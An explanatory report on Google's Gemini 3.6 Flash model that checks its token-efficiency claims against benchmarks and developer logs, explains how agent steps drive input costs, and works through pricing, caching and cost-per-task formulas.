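# Gemini 3.6 Flash: token use, coding performance and price

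## What Gemini 3.6 Flash is and why Google made it use fewer tokens

Gemini 3.6 Flash is an AI model that Google released on 21 July 2026. It accepts text, images, audio and video, and writes text. Flash is the middle tier of Google's Gemini family, between the more expensive Pro models and the faster, cheaper Flash-Lite models. Google sells 3.6 Flash mostly for coding, office work and long automated jobs, and made token efficiency its main selling point. At launch, the headline of Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, began "Best for token efficiency".

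Google built Gemini 3.6 Flash on Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had come out two months earlier. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), links to the older model's card for the architecture and training data. The new model can take in up to 1 million tokens at once and output up to 64,000, and its knowledge cutoff is March 2026.

Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* also announced two other models. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is for high-volume work. Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber finds and repairs security flaws in software, and Google planned to offer it only to governments and trusted partners. The release did not include Gemini 3.5 Pro because Google was still testing it with partners. In May, the Gemini team had promised that model for June, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported in *Gemini 3.5 Flash*.

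Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite* now lists 3.6 Flash as a previous-generation release that is still available for production use. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* gives 19 November 2026 as the model's retirement date on Google's enterprise platform. That date does not apply to the Gemini API, which developers' programs use to call the model.

### Tokens, thinking and agents

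Models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and the companies that make the models charge by the token. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts a Gemini token at roughly four characters and 100 tokens at roughly 60 to 80 English words. The input window of 3.6 Flash therefore holds about 600,000 to 800,000 words. Google charges separately for input and output, and output costs several times more per token.

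Part of that output never reaches the user. The model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, and sometimes between parts of an answer, using what are called thinking tokens. Google's *Gemini thinking* explains that developers can ask for a summary of the reasoning but pay for all of it. In this report, "output tokens" always includes thinking tokens. A short request can produce a lot of them. Willison sent Gemini 3.5 Flash an 11-token request for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle in SVG, a format in which pictures are written as code. The response used 14,403 output tokens, and he was charged just under 13 cents.

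Developers control how much Gemini 3.6 Flash reasons by choosing one of four thinking levels (minimal, low, medium or high). Google Cloud lists medium as the default. Google recommends low for chat and simple instructions, and high for tasks where careful reasoning justifies a longer wait. Minimal usually means no thinking, though Google does not guarantee that. No level sets a fixed number of tokens, and the model adjusts its reasoning to the request.

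An agent is a model run in a loop in which it calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. One pass through the loop is a step, which many testers call a turn. The software that supplies the tools and keeps the loop going is the harness. In one office-work test in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the harness gives the model a sealed-off computer containing emails, spreadsheets and PDFs, plus a tool that runs commands on it. The model issues a command, the harness returns the output, and this repeats for up to 500 steps, until the model calls a "finish" tool and hands in its files.

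Agents use far more tokens than chatbots. VentureBeat's *Google says Gemini 3.5 Flash can slash enterprise AI costs* reports that a single coding session with an agent can use orders of magnitude more tokens than a simple question and answer. Much of the excess is input. The Gemini API treats every request independently, so the model needs the record of the job so far at each new step. In a 20-step job, it reads the opening instructions 20 times, and the customer pays each time. Google reduces this cost by charging a tenth of the normal price for cached input, which is repeated input that it has already stored.

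Much of the argument over cost relies on the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of tests in knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm, runs the tests on each model and sometimes revises the mix, which changes the scores. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 55 in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), published in May, and 50 in the firm's *Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), published in July.

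### What Gemini 3.5 Flash cost to run

Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026 and promoted it as a way to save money. According to Google's *Gemini 3.5*, it could do long jobs "often at less than half the cost of other frontier models". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said companies "are already blowing their annual token budgets and it's only May", as quoted in Constellation Research's *Google launches Gemini 3.5 Flash, eyes token cost, performance balance*.

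That pitch compared the model with other companies' most capable products. Next to Google's own range it looked much worse. Artificial Analysis publishes what it costs to run the whole Index on a model, which captures both the price of a token and the number of tokens used. Willison collected the figures:

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Cost of running the Intelligence Index |
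|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 | $1.50 | $93.60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | $3.00 | $278.26 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $1.50 | $9.00 | $1,551.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $12.00 | $892.28 |

The price per token had tripled between Gemini 3 Flash and 3.5 Flash, and the cost of running the same set of tests had risen about 5.5 times. 3.5 Flash was a quarter cheaper per token than Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet the Index cost about 75% more to run on it. Artificial Analysis ran 3.5 Flash at the high thinking level, though, and a developer who left it on the default, medium, would probably have paid less.

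The model used far more input tokens than Gemini 3 Flash, while Artificial Analysis found that output had barely changed, at 73 million tokens against 72 million. At $9 per million, 73 million output tokens cost $657, which leaves nearly $900 of the bill for input. The same calculation for Gemini 3 Flash gives $216 for output and about $62 for input. The cost of input therefore rose roughly 14-fold. The higher price accounts for only a factor of three, and the rest came from the extra input tokens.

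The extra input came from extra steps. On GDPval-AA, a test of realistic office tasks in the Index, Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 49 steps per task, more than any other model tested, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash follows Anthropic and OpenAI*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 took 45, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 took 40, and Gemini 3.1 Pro took 23.

Because the model rereads everything that came before at each step, total input grows faster than the number of steps. For example, suppose a hypothetical job starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files and adds 2,000 tokens at every step. The model reads about 740,000 tokens over 23 steps and about 2.8 million over 49 steps, which is nearly four times as many tokens for roughly twice the steps. Caching makes most of those tokens cheaper, but the customer still pays for every rereading.

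Customers did get a more capable and faster model for the money. On the same office tasks, 3.5 Flash scored 1,656 on a scale like chess ratings, against 1,204 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1,314 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also produced more than 280 tokens a second, about 70% faster than its predecessor. Heavy token use was not new. In December 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) had found that Gemini 3 Flash used about 160 million tokens on an older version of the Index, among the most of any model it had tested. At $0.50 and $3 per million tokens, Gemini 3 Flash was still the most cost-efficient model at its level. After the price rise, *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, concluded that the Flash name "no longer implies a clear cost advantage" for people who run agents.

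### What developers complained about

Google's developer forum filled with complaints, many from subscribers to Antigravity, Google's coding platform. These subscribers pay a monthly fee for a usage allowance, and heavy token use locked them out partway through the day.

A subscriber to the expensive Ultra plan started the thread *I now know why Gemini 3.5 is called flash!*. The subscriber's allowance for a five-hour period appeared as five bars, and fixing one software issue used a whole bar. Claude Opus 4.6, a more expensive model, fixed five or more issues per bar. Others in the thread talked about switching to rival products. In *Very dissapointed with new token cycle*, a subscriber to the cheaper Pro plan complained that Gemini 3 Flash had been almost unlimited and that nothing was left for basic tasks. A reply in *Flash 3.5 is not a suitable replacement for Flash 3.0* made the same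 point: "Google has removed a cheap tool for solving simple tasks."

These reports are weak evidence about the model, because Google had tightened its usage limits at about the same time. One participant in the first thread blamed both changes, which seems right. *Feedback on Gemini 3.5 Flash Token Efficiency and Model Selection* is more credible. It reports that 3.5 Flash used more tokens than Gemini 3.1 Pro in long agent sessions, which fits what Artificial Analysis measured, and that usage stayed relatively high even at the low thinking level. Some posts got their facts wrong. *Gemini 3.5 Flash is actively penalizing developers who write good, efficient prompts* fairly objected to paying for hidden reasoning and needless loops, but it listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at half its real price, which made 3.5 Flash look more expensive per token than 3.1 Pro.

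The best-documented case is a thread about runaway reasoning, *thinkingLevel* (2026). A developer logged 391 calls to Gemini 3.5 Flash over two days in June, most of them for small jobs such as finding a page on a company's website. Most calls used between 700 and 2,000 thinking tokens, but 40 used more than 10,000 each and accounted for 90% of all the thinking tokens. In the worst example, the model used 63,853 thinking tokens on a 42-token question and produced no answer. At $9 per million tokens, those thinking tokens cost about 57 cents.

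The developer writes in one place that all 391 calls in the log ran at the low thinking level, and in another that the setting was added partway through. The calls cost about $26 at list price, a small part of the 435.56 Singapore dollars that the developer's account had run up by the fourth day of the month. The developer inferred that the same fault explained much of the rest. The fault may not be limited to 3.5 Flash. A second developer replied with nine sample calls to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at the low level, two of which used nearly 63,000 thinking tokens. At the medium level, the same nine inputs used between about 650 and 1,350 each. If that pattern is general, developers who chose the low level to save money could have paid more.

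Outside Google's forum, a user of Cursor, a rival coding tool, made a similar complaint in *My opinion about gemini 3.5 flash*. The user wrote that Gemini 3.5 Flash spent 1.32 million tokens on a problem that OpenAI's Codex 5.3 had solved with about 200,000. A reply offering help from Cursor's team called this "generally expected" because Flash tends to explore broadly, making more tool calls and reading more files, which can cost more on hard tasks with a lot of material. This is only one user's comparison, but the explanation matches the step counts.

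### How Google responded

Google first raised Antigravity's allowances ninefold over two increases, reset everyone's quota and added a version called Gemini 3.5 Flash (Low), which generated about 45% fewer tokens than the medium version. Android Authority's *Google's latest attempt to fix token quotas is here* reports how Varun Mohan, the Google DeepMind director who works on Antigravity, answered a user who asked whether anyone had tested the model before launch. He said the team had been using it internally and had made it good and fast at complex tasks, but had a blind spot in measuring token use on simpler ones.

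Gemini 3.6 Flash followed in July. In its API release notes, Google described the model as "resolving developer feedback around output verbosity". Google said in the launch announcement that the model used 17% fewer output tokens on the Intelligence Index and up to 65% fewer on some other tests. It also cut the output price and promised fewer reasoning steps and tool calls. By the rough calculation above, output made up only about 42% of the cost of running the Index on 3.5 Flash, so reducing steps and tool calls matters at least as much as shortening output. The announcement did not mention the 60,000-token spikes.

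Since 8 October 2026, Google has redirected all Gemini API requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so developers can no longer compare the two models through the API.

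## How to check the claim that it uses fewer tokens

Developers who kept their usage logs from Gemini 3.5 Flash can compare them with new ones. Everyone else has to rely on published measurements. Google based its claim on two of these. Gemini 3.6 Flash used 17% fewer output tokens than 3.5 Flash on the Intelligence Index, and up to 65% fewer on some benchmarks such as DeepSWE. DeepSWE is a set of 113 long software tasks that the company Datacurve wrote from scratch.

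These figures describe different kinds of work. The 17% is an average across the many tests in the Index, while the 65% is the largest saving Google mentioned. News coverage has sometimes confused the two. For example, Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026) put the saving at "up to 17%", but Google used "up to" only for the 65%.

| Test | Output tokens per task, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Output tokens per task, Gemini 3.6 Flash | Reduction |
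|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | about 28,000 | about 23,000 | 17.9% |
| DeepSWE | about 276,000 | about 97,000 | 64.9% |

The reduction is the old count minus the new count, divided by the old count. On DeepSWE that is 179,000 ÷ 276,000, or 64.9%, which matches Google's figure. On the Index it is 5,000 ÷ 28,000, or 17.9%, slightly more than Google's 17%. Rounding explains the difference, since counts given to the nearest thousand would fit any reduction between about 15% and 21%.

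So the percentages follow from the counts. The counts themselves have uneven support.

### The Index figure and the time per task

Artificial Analysis did not include the 28,000 and 23,000 token figures in its launch article, but it published enough data to check the 23,000. It measured Gemini 3.6 Flash at 304 output tokens per second before launch and put the average time per task at 1.3 minutes, or 78 seconds. At that speed, 23,000 tokens would take about 76 seconds, which is close to the reported average.

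They also leave almost no time for anything except generating text. An agent that has to wait for a slow test suite or a web page will take longer than 1.3 minutes, no matter how few tokens it uses.

Gemini 3.5 Flash took 2.7 minutes per task, more than twice as long as the new model. At the new model's speed of 304 tokens per second, the older model's 28,000 tokens would have taken about 1.5 minutes. By this estimate, shorter output accounts for roughly a quarter of a minute of the 1.4 minutes saved, and faster generation accounts for the rest.

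The older model's time is harder to explain. In May, Artificial Analysis measured 3.5 Flash at more than 280 tokens per second, and at that speed 28,000 tokens would take about 1.7 minutes. Either the model had become slower by July or something other than generating text took up the remaining minute. Speed also depends on how busy Google's servers are, so a measurement from before the launch may not hold once customers start using the model. The token saving doesn't depend on server load, which makes it safer to plan around than the speed.

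A model can also use fewer tokens by stopping before it solves a problem, which would not make it more efficient. That doesn't seem to have happened here, at least on average, since both models scored 50 on the Index. However, Artificial Analysis ran 3.6 Flash at the high thinking level, and the default is medium. The 17% reduction may not apply to developers who use the default.

### The DeepSWE figure and the "276 to 97 tokens" mistake

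The 276,000 figure comes from Datacurve's public leaderboard. A copy from 20 June 2026, shared in *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (theanonymousone, 2026), lists Gemini 3.5 Flash at the medium thinking level with an average of "276k" output tokens. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, every configuration attempts each of the 113 tasks four times. The average therefore covers about 452 attempts, minus any that Datacurve excluded for technical faults.

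That copy is a month older than Gemini 3.6 Flash, so it can't confirm the 97,000 figure. The text of Google's announcement gives the percentage but not the counts. Taking 65% off 276,000 leaves 96,600, which rounds to 97,000, so the figure is consistent with what Google said. It can be checked directly against Epoch AI's data export, which includes the average output tokens and steps for each configuration.

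The news article *Google Cuts Gemini 3.6 Flash Tokens for Coding Tasks* (Horsey, 2026) leaves out the thousands when it says the model reduced token usage "from 276 to 97 in deep software engineering tasks". A developer who took these numbers literally would underestimate the output of a long coding job by a factor of a thousand. By Google's rule of thumb, 276 tokens is around 165 to 220 words, which is too few for any model to investigate an unfamiliar codebase, write a new feature and test it. The real average was 276,000 tokens, or around 165,000 to 220,000 words.

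Even with the right units, the 65% reduction can mislead, because Gemini 3.5 Flash used more output tokens per task than any other model on that leaderboard. The other eight used between 46,000 and 196,000. At 97,000, Gemini 3.6 Flash would fall in the middle of the group and still use about twice as many as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Datacurve ran 3.5 Flash at the medium thinking level, but Google DeepMind's model card for 3.6 Flash does not give the level used for its DeepSWE result. If Google used a lower level for the new model, part of the saving came from the setting. The average can also fall because a few very long runs disappear, even if the typical run barely changes. In the developer's log from June, for example, about a tenth of the calls produced 90% of the thinking tokens. A median would help show whether the typical run uses fewer tokens, but neither Google nor Datacurve's leaderboard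 gives one.

Google's announcement gives two results for DeepSWE, in separate paragraphs, that measure different things and don't conflict. One is a reduction in output tokens of up to 65%. The other is the share of tasks solved, which was 49% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 37% for 3.5 Flash. In a note titled *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the blogger Sébastien read both as measures of the same improvement and thought Google had contradicted itself.

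Dividing output tokens per attempt by the share of attempts that succeed gives about 746,000 output tokens per solved task for the old model and 198,000 for the new one, a reduction of about 73%.

Sébastien advised using the 17% figure and ignoring the 65%, which he called a single favorable benchmark. That is sensible for a mix of everyday requests, but probably too pessimistic for long coding jobs, where there is good reason to expect a larger saving.

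### Why long jobs save more

An agent's total output is the number of steps multiplied by the average output per step. A single question has only one step, so the model can save tokens only by writing less. On a long job it can also take fewer steps, and the two savings compound. If a model takes 40% fewer steps and writes 40% less at each one, its output falls to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of what it was, a 64% saving, which is close to the DeepSWE result. The Index mixes long jobs with single questions, so its average saving is smaller.

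At launch, Google promised fewer steps and tool calls. In its developer documentation, it also reports less "execution loop spiraling", in which an agent keeps repeating actions without making progress, and fewer unwanted edits to code. After an unwanted edit, the agent may need several more steps to notice the damage, find the cause and undo it. These claims are plausible, but Google gives no step counts.

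Datacurve's June figures help narrow down where the saving came from. The last column below is output divided by the number of steps, rounded to the nearest hundred.

| Model and thinking level on DeepSWE | Output tokens per task | Steps per task | Output tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (medium) | 276,000 | 86 | 3,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 196,000 | 81 | 2,400 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 135,000 | 120 | 1,100 |
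| Claude Fable 5 (max) | 119,000 | 88 | 1,400 |
| GLM-5.2 (max) | 78,000 | 129 | 600 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (high) | 76,000 | 134 | 600 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 71,000 | 70 | 1,000 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 59,000 | 149 | 400 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 46,000 | 82 | 600 |

On these tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote between two and eight times as much at each step as every other model except Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its number of steps was not unusual, since five of the other eight models took more.

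Fewer steps alone can't explain the 65% saving. At 3,200 tokens per step, Gemini 3.6 Flash would have had to finish in about 30 steps to use only 97,000 tokens, but the lowest average on the leaderboard was 70 steps. If it had matched that average, it would have written about 1,400 tokens per step, less than half as much as before. So most of the DeepSWE saving probably came from writing less at each step, even if it also took fewer steps.

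Office work may be different. On GDPval-AA, 3.5 Flash did take an unusually large number of steps, so reducing them could save far more tokens there, mostly input tokens.

### How fewer steps reduce input

Google's percentages cover only output tokens, but agent work usually involves far more input than output. *larger llms cheaper for agentic tasks*, a blog post about a financial research task, reports that an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 91,591 input tokens, 4,467 output tokens and about 11 steps per run over ten runs. That is about 20 input tokens for every output token.

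Rereading the record at each step causes this, and a formula gives the size of the effect. If a job starts with *c* tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds *a* tokens to the record, the model reads *c* tokens at the first step, *c* + *a* at the second, *c* + 2*a* at the third, and so on. Over *n* steps this comes to:

total input = *n* × *c* + *a* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

The first part is the starting material, which the model reads *n* times. The second part is everything added along the way, and it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

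The hypothetical job from earlier starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per step. If it runs for 100 steps, the starting material accounts for 1 million input tokens and the accumulated record for 9.9 million, or 10.9 million in total. If the agent finishes in 50 steps, the two parts shrink to 0.5 million and 2.45 million, for a total of 2.95 million, so halving the steps cuts the input by 73%.

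The size of this effect depends on the job. An agent that begins with 200,000 tokens of documents and adds only 500 per step reads about 22.5 million tokens over 100 steps and 10.6 million over 50. Halving the steps saves only 53% here because the starting documents make up most of the input. Halving the steps in a long job generally cuts input by between a half and three quarters. The formula assumes that the harness sends the full record at every step. Some harnesses shorten or summarize old material, so input grows more slowly and cutting steps saves less.

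Shorter thinking can reduce input too. *Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini Omni* (2026), a developer's write-up of tests on the older model, notes that 3.5 Flash carries its reasoning from one turn into the next by default, which helps it stay consistent but adds to the input. Google's list of API changes for 3.6 Flash doesn't mention a change to this default. If the new model works the same way, a thinking token from step 10 of a 100-step job goes back into the model 90 times. Even at the cached price, reading the token 90 times costs more than generating it once.

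In the formula, shorter thinking means a smaller *a*. If the 50-step job adds 1,500 tokens per step instead of 2,000, its input drops from 2.95 million tokens to about 2.3 million.

None of this proves that customers' input fell by any particular amount. The published evidence from the Index is not encouraging, because Artificial Analysis attributed the lower cost per task to shorter output and the lower output price, and did not mention input. Anyone with logs from both models can check by comparing the number of steps and the total input, as well as output tokens, the figure Google advertised.

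### Where the model can take more steps

In its documentation, Google notes an exception for routine work on the frontend, the part of a website or app that users see. Gemini 3.6 Flash can add exploratory steps to this work because it is more likely than 3.5 Flash to run a diagnostic script before it changes anything. Google says that running the script first also makes the model more accurate on complex tasks.

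On a complicated bug, looking around first can prevent a long series of wrong guesses. If the task is to change the color of a button, there is little to find out and the extra steps are mostly waste. They also add proportionally more to a short job. With the same starting figures as before, a five-step job uses 70,000 input tokens and a seven-step job uses 112,000, which is 60% more. Google does not say how often this happens, so a team that mostly makes small frontend changes shouldn't count on either of the advertised savings.

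Loops also still occur. In August 2026, Migdał tested a range of models on Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around (*Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro*). On the eight introductory levels, Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in 88% of its attempts but took an average of 92 steps, while Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 92% with an average of eight. Migdał attributed the extra steps to Flash acting a lot and thinking too little.

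The next stage had 15 harder levels, and Gemini 3.6 Flash solved six. Migdał's results list 207.8 million "output tokens" for one level that ended without a solution after 55 minutes. Nearly all of these must have been input tokens, most of them cached, from the agent repeatedly rereading a growing record. At 304 tokens per second, the model could have generated only about a million tokens in that time, and 207.8 million output tokens would have cost more than $1,500, not the listed $44.35.

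Migdał did not test Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the result doesn't contradict Google's claim that the new model loops less than the old one. A puzzle game is also very different from most paid work. But the test shows that 3.6 Flash could still get stuck for an hour at considerable expense, so anyone who runs it unattended needs a limit on steps or spending.

### How Google achieved the saving

Google has not explained it. Google DeepMind's model card doesn't describe any change that would make the model use fewer tokens.

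One weak clue comes from *Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, where a commenter recalled an interview with Google's Logan Kilpatrick. According to the commenter, Kilpatrick said that Gemini 3 Flash and 3.5 Flash shared the same pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text and other material. All the gains since then, he reportedly said, had come from post-training, which shapes how a model reasons, answers and uses tools. Another participant found this odd, since it would mean that Google had done no significant pre-training for about a year. The remark is second-hand and concerns the two earlier models, but 3.6 Flash came out only two months after 3.5 Flash, and a change in post-training would fit that schedule.

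The following is general knowledge about how developers shorten a model's reasoning, and there is no evidence that Google used a particular method. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends only on whether the answer is correct, training doesn't reward shorter reasoning. The model may learn to check its work five times because the fifth check occasionally catches an error.

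The simplest remedy is to penalize length. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, minus 0.05 for every 1,000 tokens, and a wrong answer earns nothing. A correct answer of 2,000 tokens scores 0.9 and one of 8,000 tokens scores 0.6, so training favors the shorter one. The penalty has to be small. At 0.15 per 1,000 tokens, the 8,000-token answer would score −0.2, less than a wrong answer, and the model would learn to give up on hard problems. Developers can avoid this by comparing lengths only among correct answers to the same problem, so the model isn't penalized when a hard problem always takes 8,000 tokens.

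Another method is to collect many answers to each problem and train the model to imitate the shortest correct ones. Developers can also put a token limit in the instructions and reward the model for staying within it, which teaches it to reason at different lengths on request. For agents, developers can likewise reduce the reward with each step or tool call, or train the model on the shortest successful runs.

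All of these methods risk cutting reasoning that the model needed. Artificial Analysis measured a drop of three percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Shorter reasoning may have caused it, but a drop that small could have other causes, and there is no way to tell without an explanation from Google.

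## How to work out what a task costs

Google has changed the prices of Gemini 3.6 Flash once since launch and will change them again on 1 January 2027.

| Model and period | Input, per million tokens | Cached input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $1.50 | $0.15 | $9.00 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, from 21 July 2026 | $1.50 | $0.15 | $7.50 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, from 13 August 2026 | $0.75 | $0.075 | $3.75 |
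| Gemini 3.6 Flash, from 1 January 2027 | $1.50 | $0.15 | $7.50 |

At launch, Google lowered the output price by a sixth. Google DeepMind's launch comparison lists the same input price for both models. In August, Google halved all prices until 31 December.

Google announced the lower rate on 13 August with the release of Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most announcements mention it only as the price of that model. Doshi (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash*, puts the new model's introductory price at half the original price of 3.6 Flash, as do Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026) and Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026). Google's release notes for that day don't mention a cut for 3.6 Flash. The best evidence for the date comes from the Chinese technology site IT之家, whose *谷歌推出Gemini 3.7 Flash模型，首发优惠价为原3.6 Flash的一半* (2026), published the next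 morning, reports that 3.6 Flash would get the same offer until the end of the year. Google's price list for the Gemini API confirms the rates and the end date.

Google Cloud also gives 3.6 Flash the lower rate, although its price page could easily mislead a customer. In late August, the notice at the top of the page named 3.7 Flash and 3.6 Flash as the discounted models. By late November, the notice named 3.8 Flash instead of 3.6 Flash, but the table below it still listed 3.6 Flash at $0.75 and $3.75, with those prices lasting until 31 December. Google Cloud applies the discount as a 50% credit on spending, so a report of charges before credits may show the full price. It also charges 10% more for requests sent to a US or EU endpoint instead of the global one.

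The 2027 prices may hardly matter on Google Cloud, because the model's listed retirement date there has already passed. LLM Gateway, a reseller that offers 3.6 Flash through Google Cloud, expects to lose it on 28 January 2027. The Gemini API is a safer basis for a 2027 budget. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, lists no shutdown notice or price change for 3.6 Flash between late October and 3 December.

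### What counts as input and output

Google Cloud includes a count of thinking tokens with each response, so a developer can see how much of the output bill is for reasoning.

Text, images, audio and video all cost the same per input token. An image takes 1,120 tokens at the default resolution, according to Google Cloud, so 1,000 images cost 84 cents at the introductory price. Since 1 September, the model has been able to select which frames, transcripts or audio to process in long videos, which Google says can cut token use by up to 88%.

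Tool descriptions also count as input, and the harness normally sends them at every step. An agent with 30,000 tokens of tool descriptions reads 1.5 million tokens of descriptions over 50 steps, which costs $1.13 at the introductory input price, or 11 cents if Google has cached them. In November, Google added a preview feature to the Gemini API, which works with 3.6 Flash, that loads a tool's description only when the model needs it. This should help agents that have many tools but use few of them.

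Gemini 3.6 Flash has no surcharge for long inputs, unlike Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google doubles the input price of 3.1 Pro once a request passes 200,000 tokens. The record of an agent's work can easily exceed that on a long job.

### Slower, faster and free service

Google sells the same model at several speeds. These are the prices per million tokens until 31 December, and all of them double on 1 January:

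| | Standard | Batch or flex | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $0.75 | $0.375 | $1.35 |
| Cached input | $0.075 | $0.0375 | $0.135 |
| Output | $3.75 | $1.875 | $6.75 |

With batch, a developer submits many requests together and collects the answers later. This works well for unrelated requests, such as sorting a backlog of support emails, but badly for an agent, because each step depends on the previous result. Flex costs the same as batch and takes requests one at a time, but it is slower and less dependable than standard. It is the more practical discount for agents when nobody is waiting for the results. Priority costs 80% more than standard and puts a request ahead of ordinary traffic.

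Google Cloud has another half-price option, the Deferred tier, for work that can wait up to 24 hours. The *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list 3.6 Flash among the supported models on 16 November, three days before the model's listed retirement.

Web searches cost extra. Each account gets 5,000 free searches a month, shared across all Gemini 3 and newer models, and then pays $14 per 1,000, or 1.4 cents each. One request can set off several searches, and Google charges for each one. At the introductory price, a search costs as much as about 3,700 output tokens. If a research agent makes 30 searches, they add 42 cents to the bill, which can be as much as the tokens cost. Google Maps lookups cost the same and have their own free allowance of 5,000.

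The Gemini API also has a free tier that covers input and output on 3.6 Flash. Google limits how many requests a free user can make and uses the content to improve its products, so it is fine for a first trial but not for confidential files. The free tier doesn't include batch or flex, and search works only in Google AI Studio, the company's website for trying out models.

### When caching pays

Google can apply the cached price automatically when a request starts with the same text as a recent one, but it doesn't guarantee this. Developers can also create a cache themselves and keep it for a set time. Storing it costs $0.50 per million tokens per hour until 31 December and $1.00 afterwards.

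Suppose a company stores a 200,000-token manual for an eight-hour day so that employees can ask questions about it. Storage costs 80 cents, and reading the manual into the cache costs 15 cents at the normal input price. Each question then costs 1.5 cents in cached input instead of 15 cents, a saving of 13.5 cents. The cache saves money overall from the eighth question. The break-even point won't change in January because all the prices double together.

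For an agent, the automatic discount usually matters most, because every request repeats the record so far. If a harness changes anything earlier in the record, such as by rewriting old material to shorten it or changing the instructions halfway through, everything after the change costs full price. On 3 December, Google introduced a way to change instructions and tools during a conversation without losing the cache, but only for Gemini 4 models.

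### The cost per task

The cost per task is the number of tokens of each kind multiplied by its price:

cost per task = (*N* × input price + *C* × cached price + *O* × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

*N* is the number of new input tokens, *C* the number of cached input tokens and *O* the number of output tokens, including thinking tokens. All three are totals over every step of the job. Searches and cache storage cost extra.

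The hypothetical agent from earlier starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 to the record at each step, so it reads 2.95 million tokens over 50 steps. If the model writes 800 of the tokens added at each step and the rest are results from its tools, it writes 40,000 tokens in total.

If caching works perfectly, each token costs the full input price only once. The full price applies to the 10,000 tokens at the start and the 2,000 added at each of the next 49 steps, or 108,000 tokens in total. The other 2.842 million are cached.

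| | 2026, no caching | 2026, full caching | 2027, no caching | 2027, full caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $2.21 | $0.08 | $4.43 | $0.16 |
| Cached input | none | $0.21 | none | $0.43 |
| Output | $0.15 | $0.15 | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Total | $2.36 | $0.44 | $4.73 | $0.89 |

Caching cuts the job's bill by 81%, so the job costs less with caching at the full 2027 price than without caching at the introductory half price.

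Real agents won't reach the lowest figures. If Google's cache misses a fifth of the repeated tokens, for example, the 2026 cost rises from 44 cents to 83 cents. A developer whose bills seem too high should check what share of input Google billed at the cached price before looking for a cheaper model.

The other adjustments are simple multiplications. Flex would bring the fully cached 2026 job down to 22 cents, and priority would raise it to 80 cents. Doubling the agent's steps from 50 to 100 would have a larger effect, nearly tripling the cost with full caching to $1.26.

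The example also shows that the launch price cut saved little on this kind of work. With full caching and the same number of tokens, the job would have cost 95 cents on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 89 cents on 3.6 Flash at its launch price, a saving of about 6%. Without caching, the saving would have been just over 1%.

### The cost per solved task

An attempt that fails still costs money. Google Cloud doesn't charge for requests that end in an error, but it does charge for a wrong answer. To include failures, divide by the success rate:

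cost per solved task = cost per task ÷ share of attempts that succeed

If 100 attempts cost 44 cents each and 49 succeed, the developer has spent $44 on 49 solutions, or about 90 cents each.

Based on the published DeepSWE results and launch prices, output cost about $2.48 per attempt on 3.5 Flash and $0.73 on 3.6 Flash. Their success rates were 37% and 49%, so the output cost per solved task fell 78%, from $6.71 to $1.48. These figures leave out input, so the total cost per solved task was higher and probably fell by a smaller percentage.

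The formula gives an average over many tasks, so a developer who keeps retrying one task can't count on a solution after about two attempts. A 49% success rate could come from a model that solves every task about half the time, or from one that always solves about half the tasks and never solves the rest. In the second case, retrying a failed task adds to the bill without ever solving it.

It also assumes that checking the result is free. That may be nearly true if a program can test the work automatically, but often a person has to look at it. The cost of checking belongs with the cost of the attempt:

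cost per solved task = (cost per task + cost of checking) ÷ share of attempts that succeed

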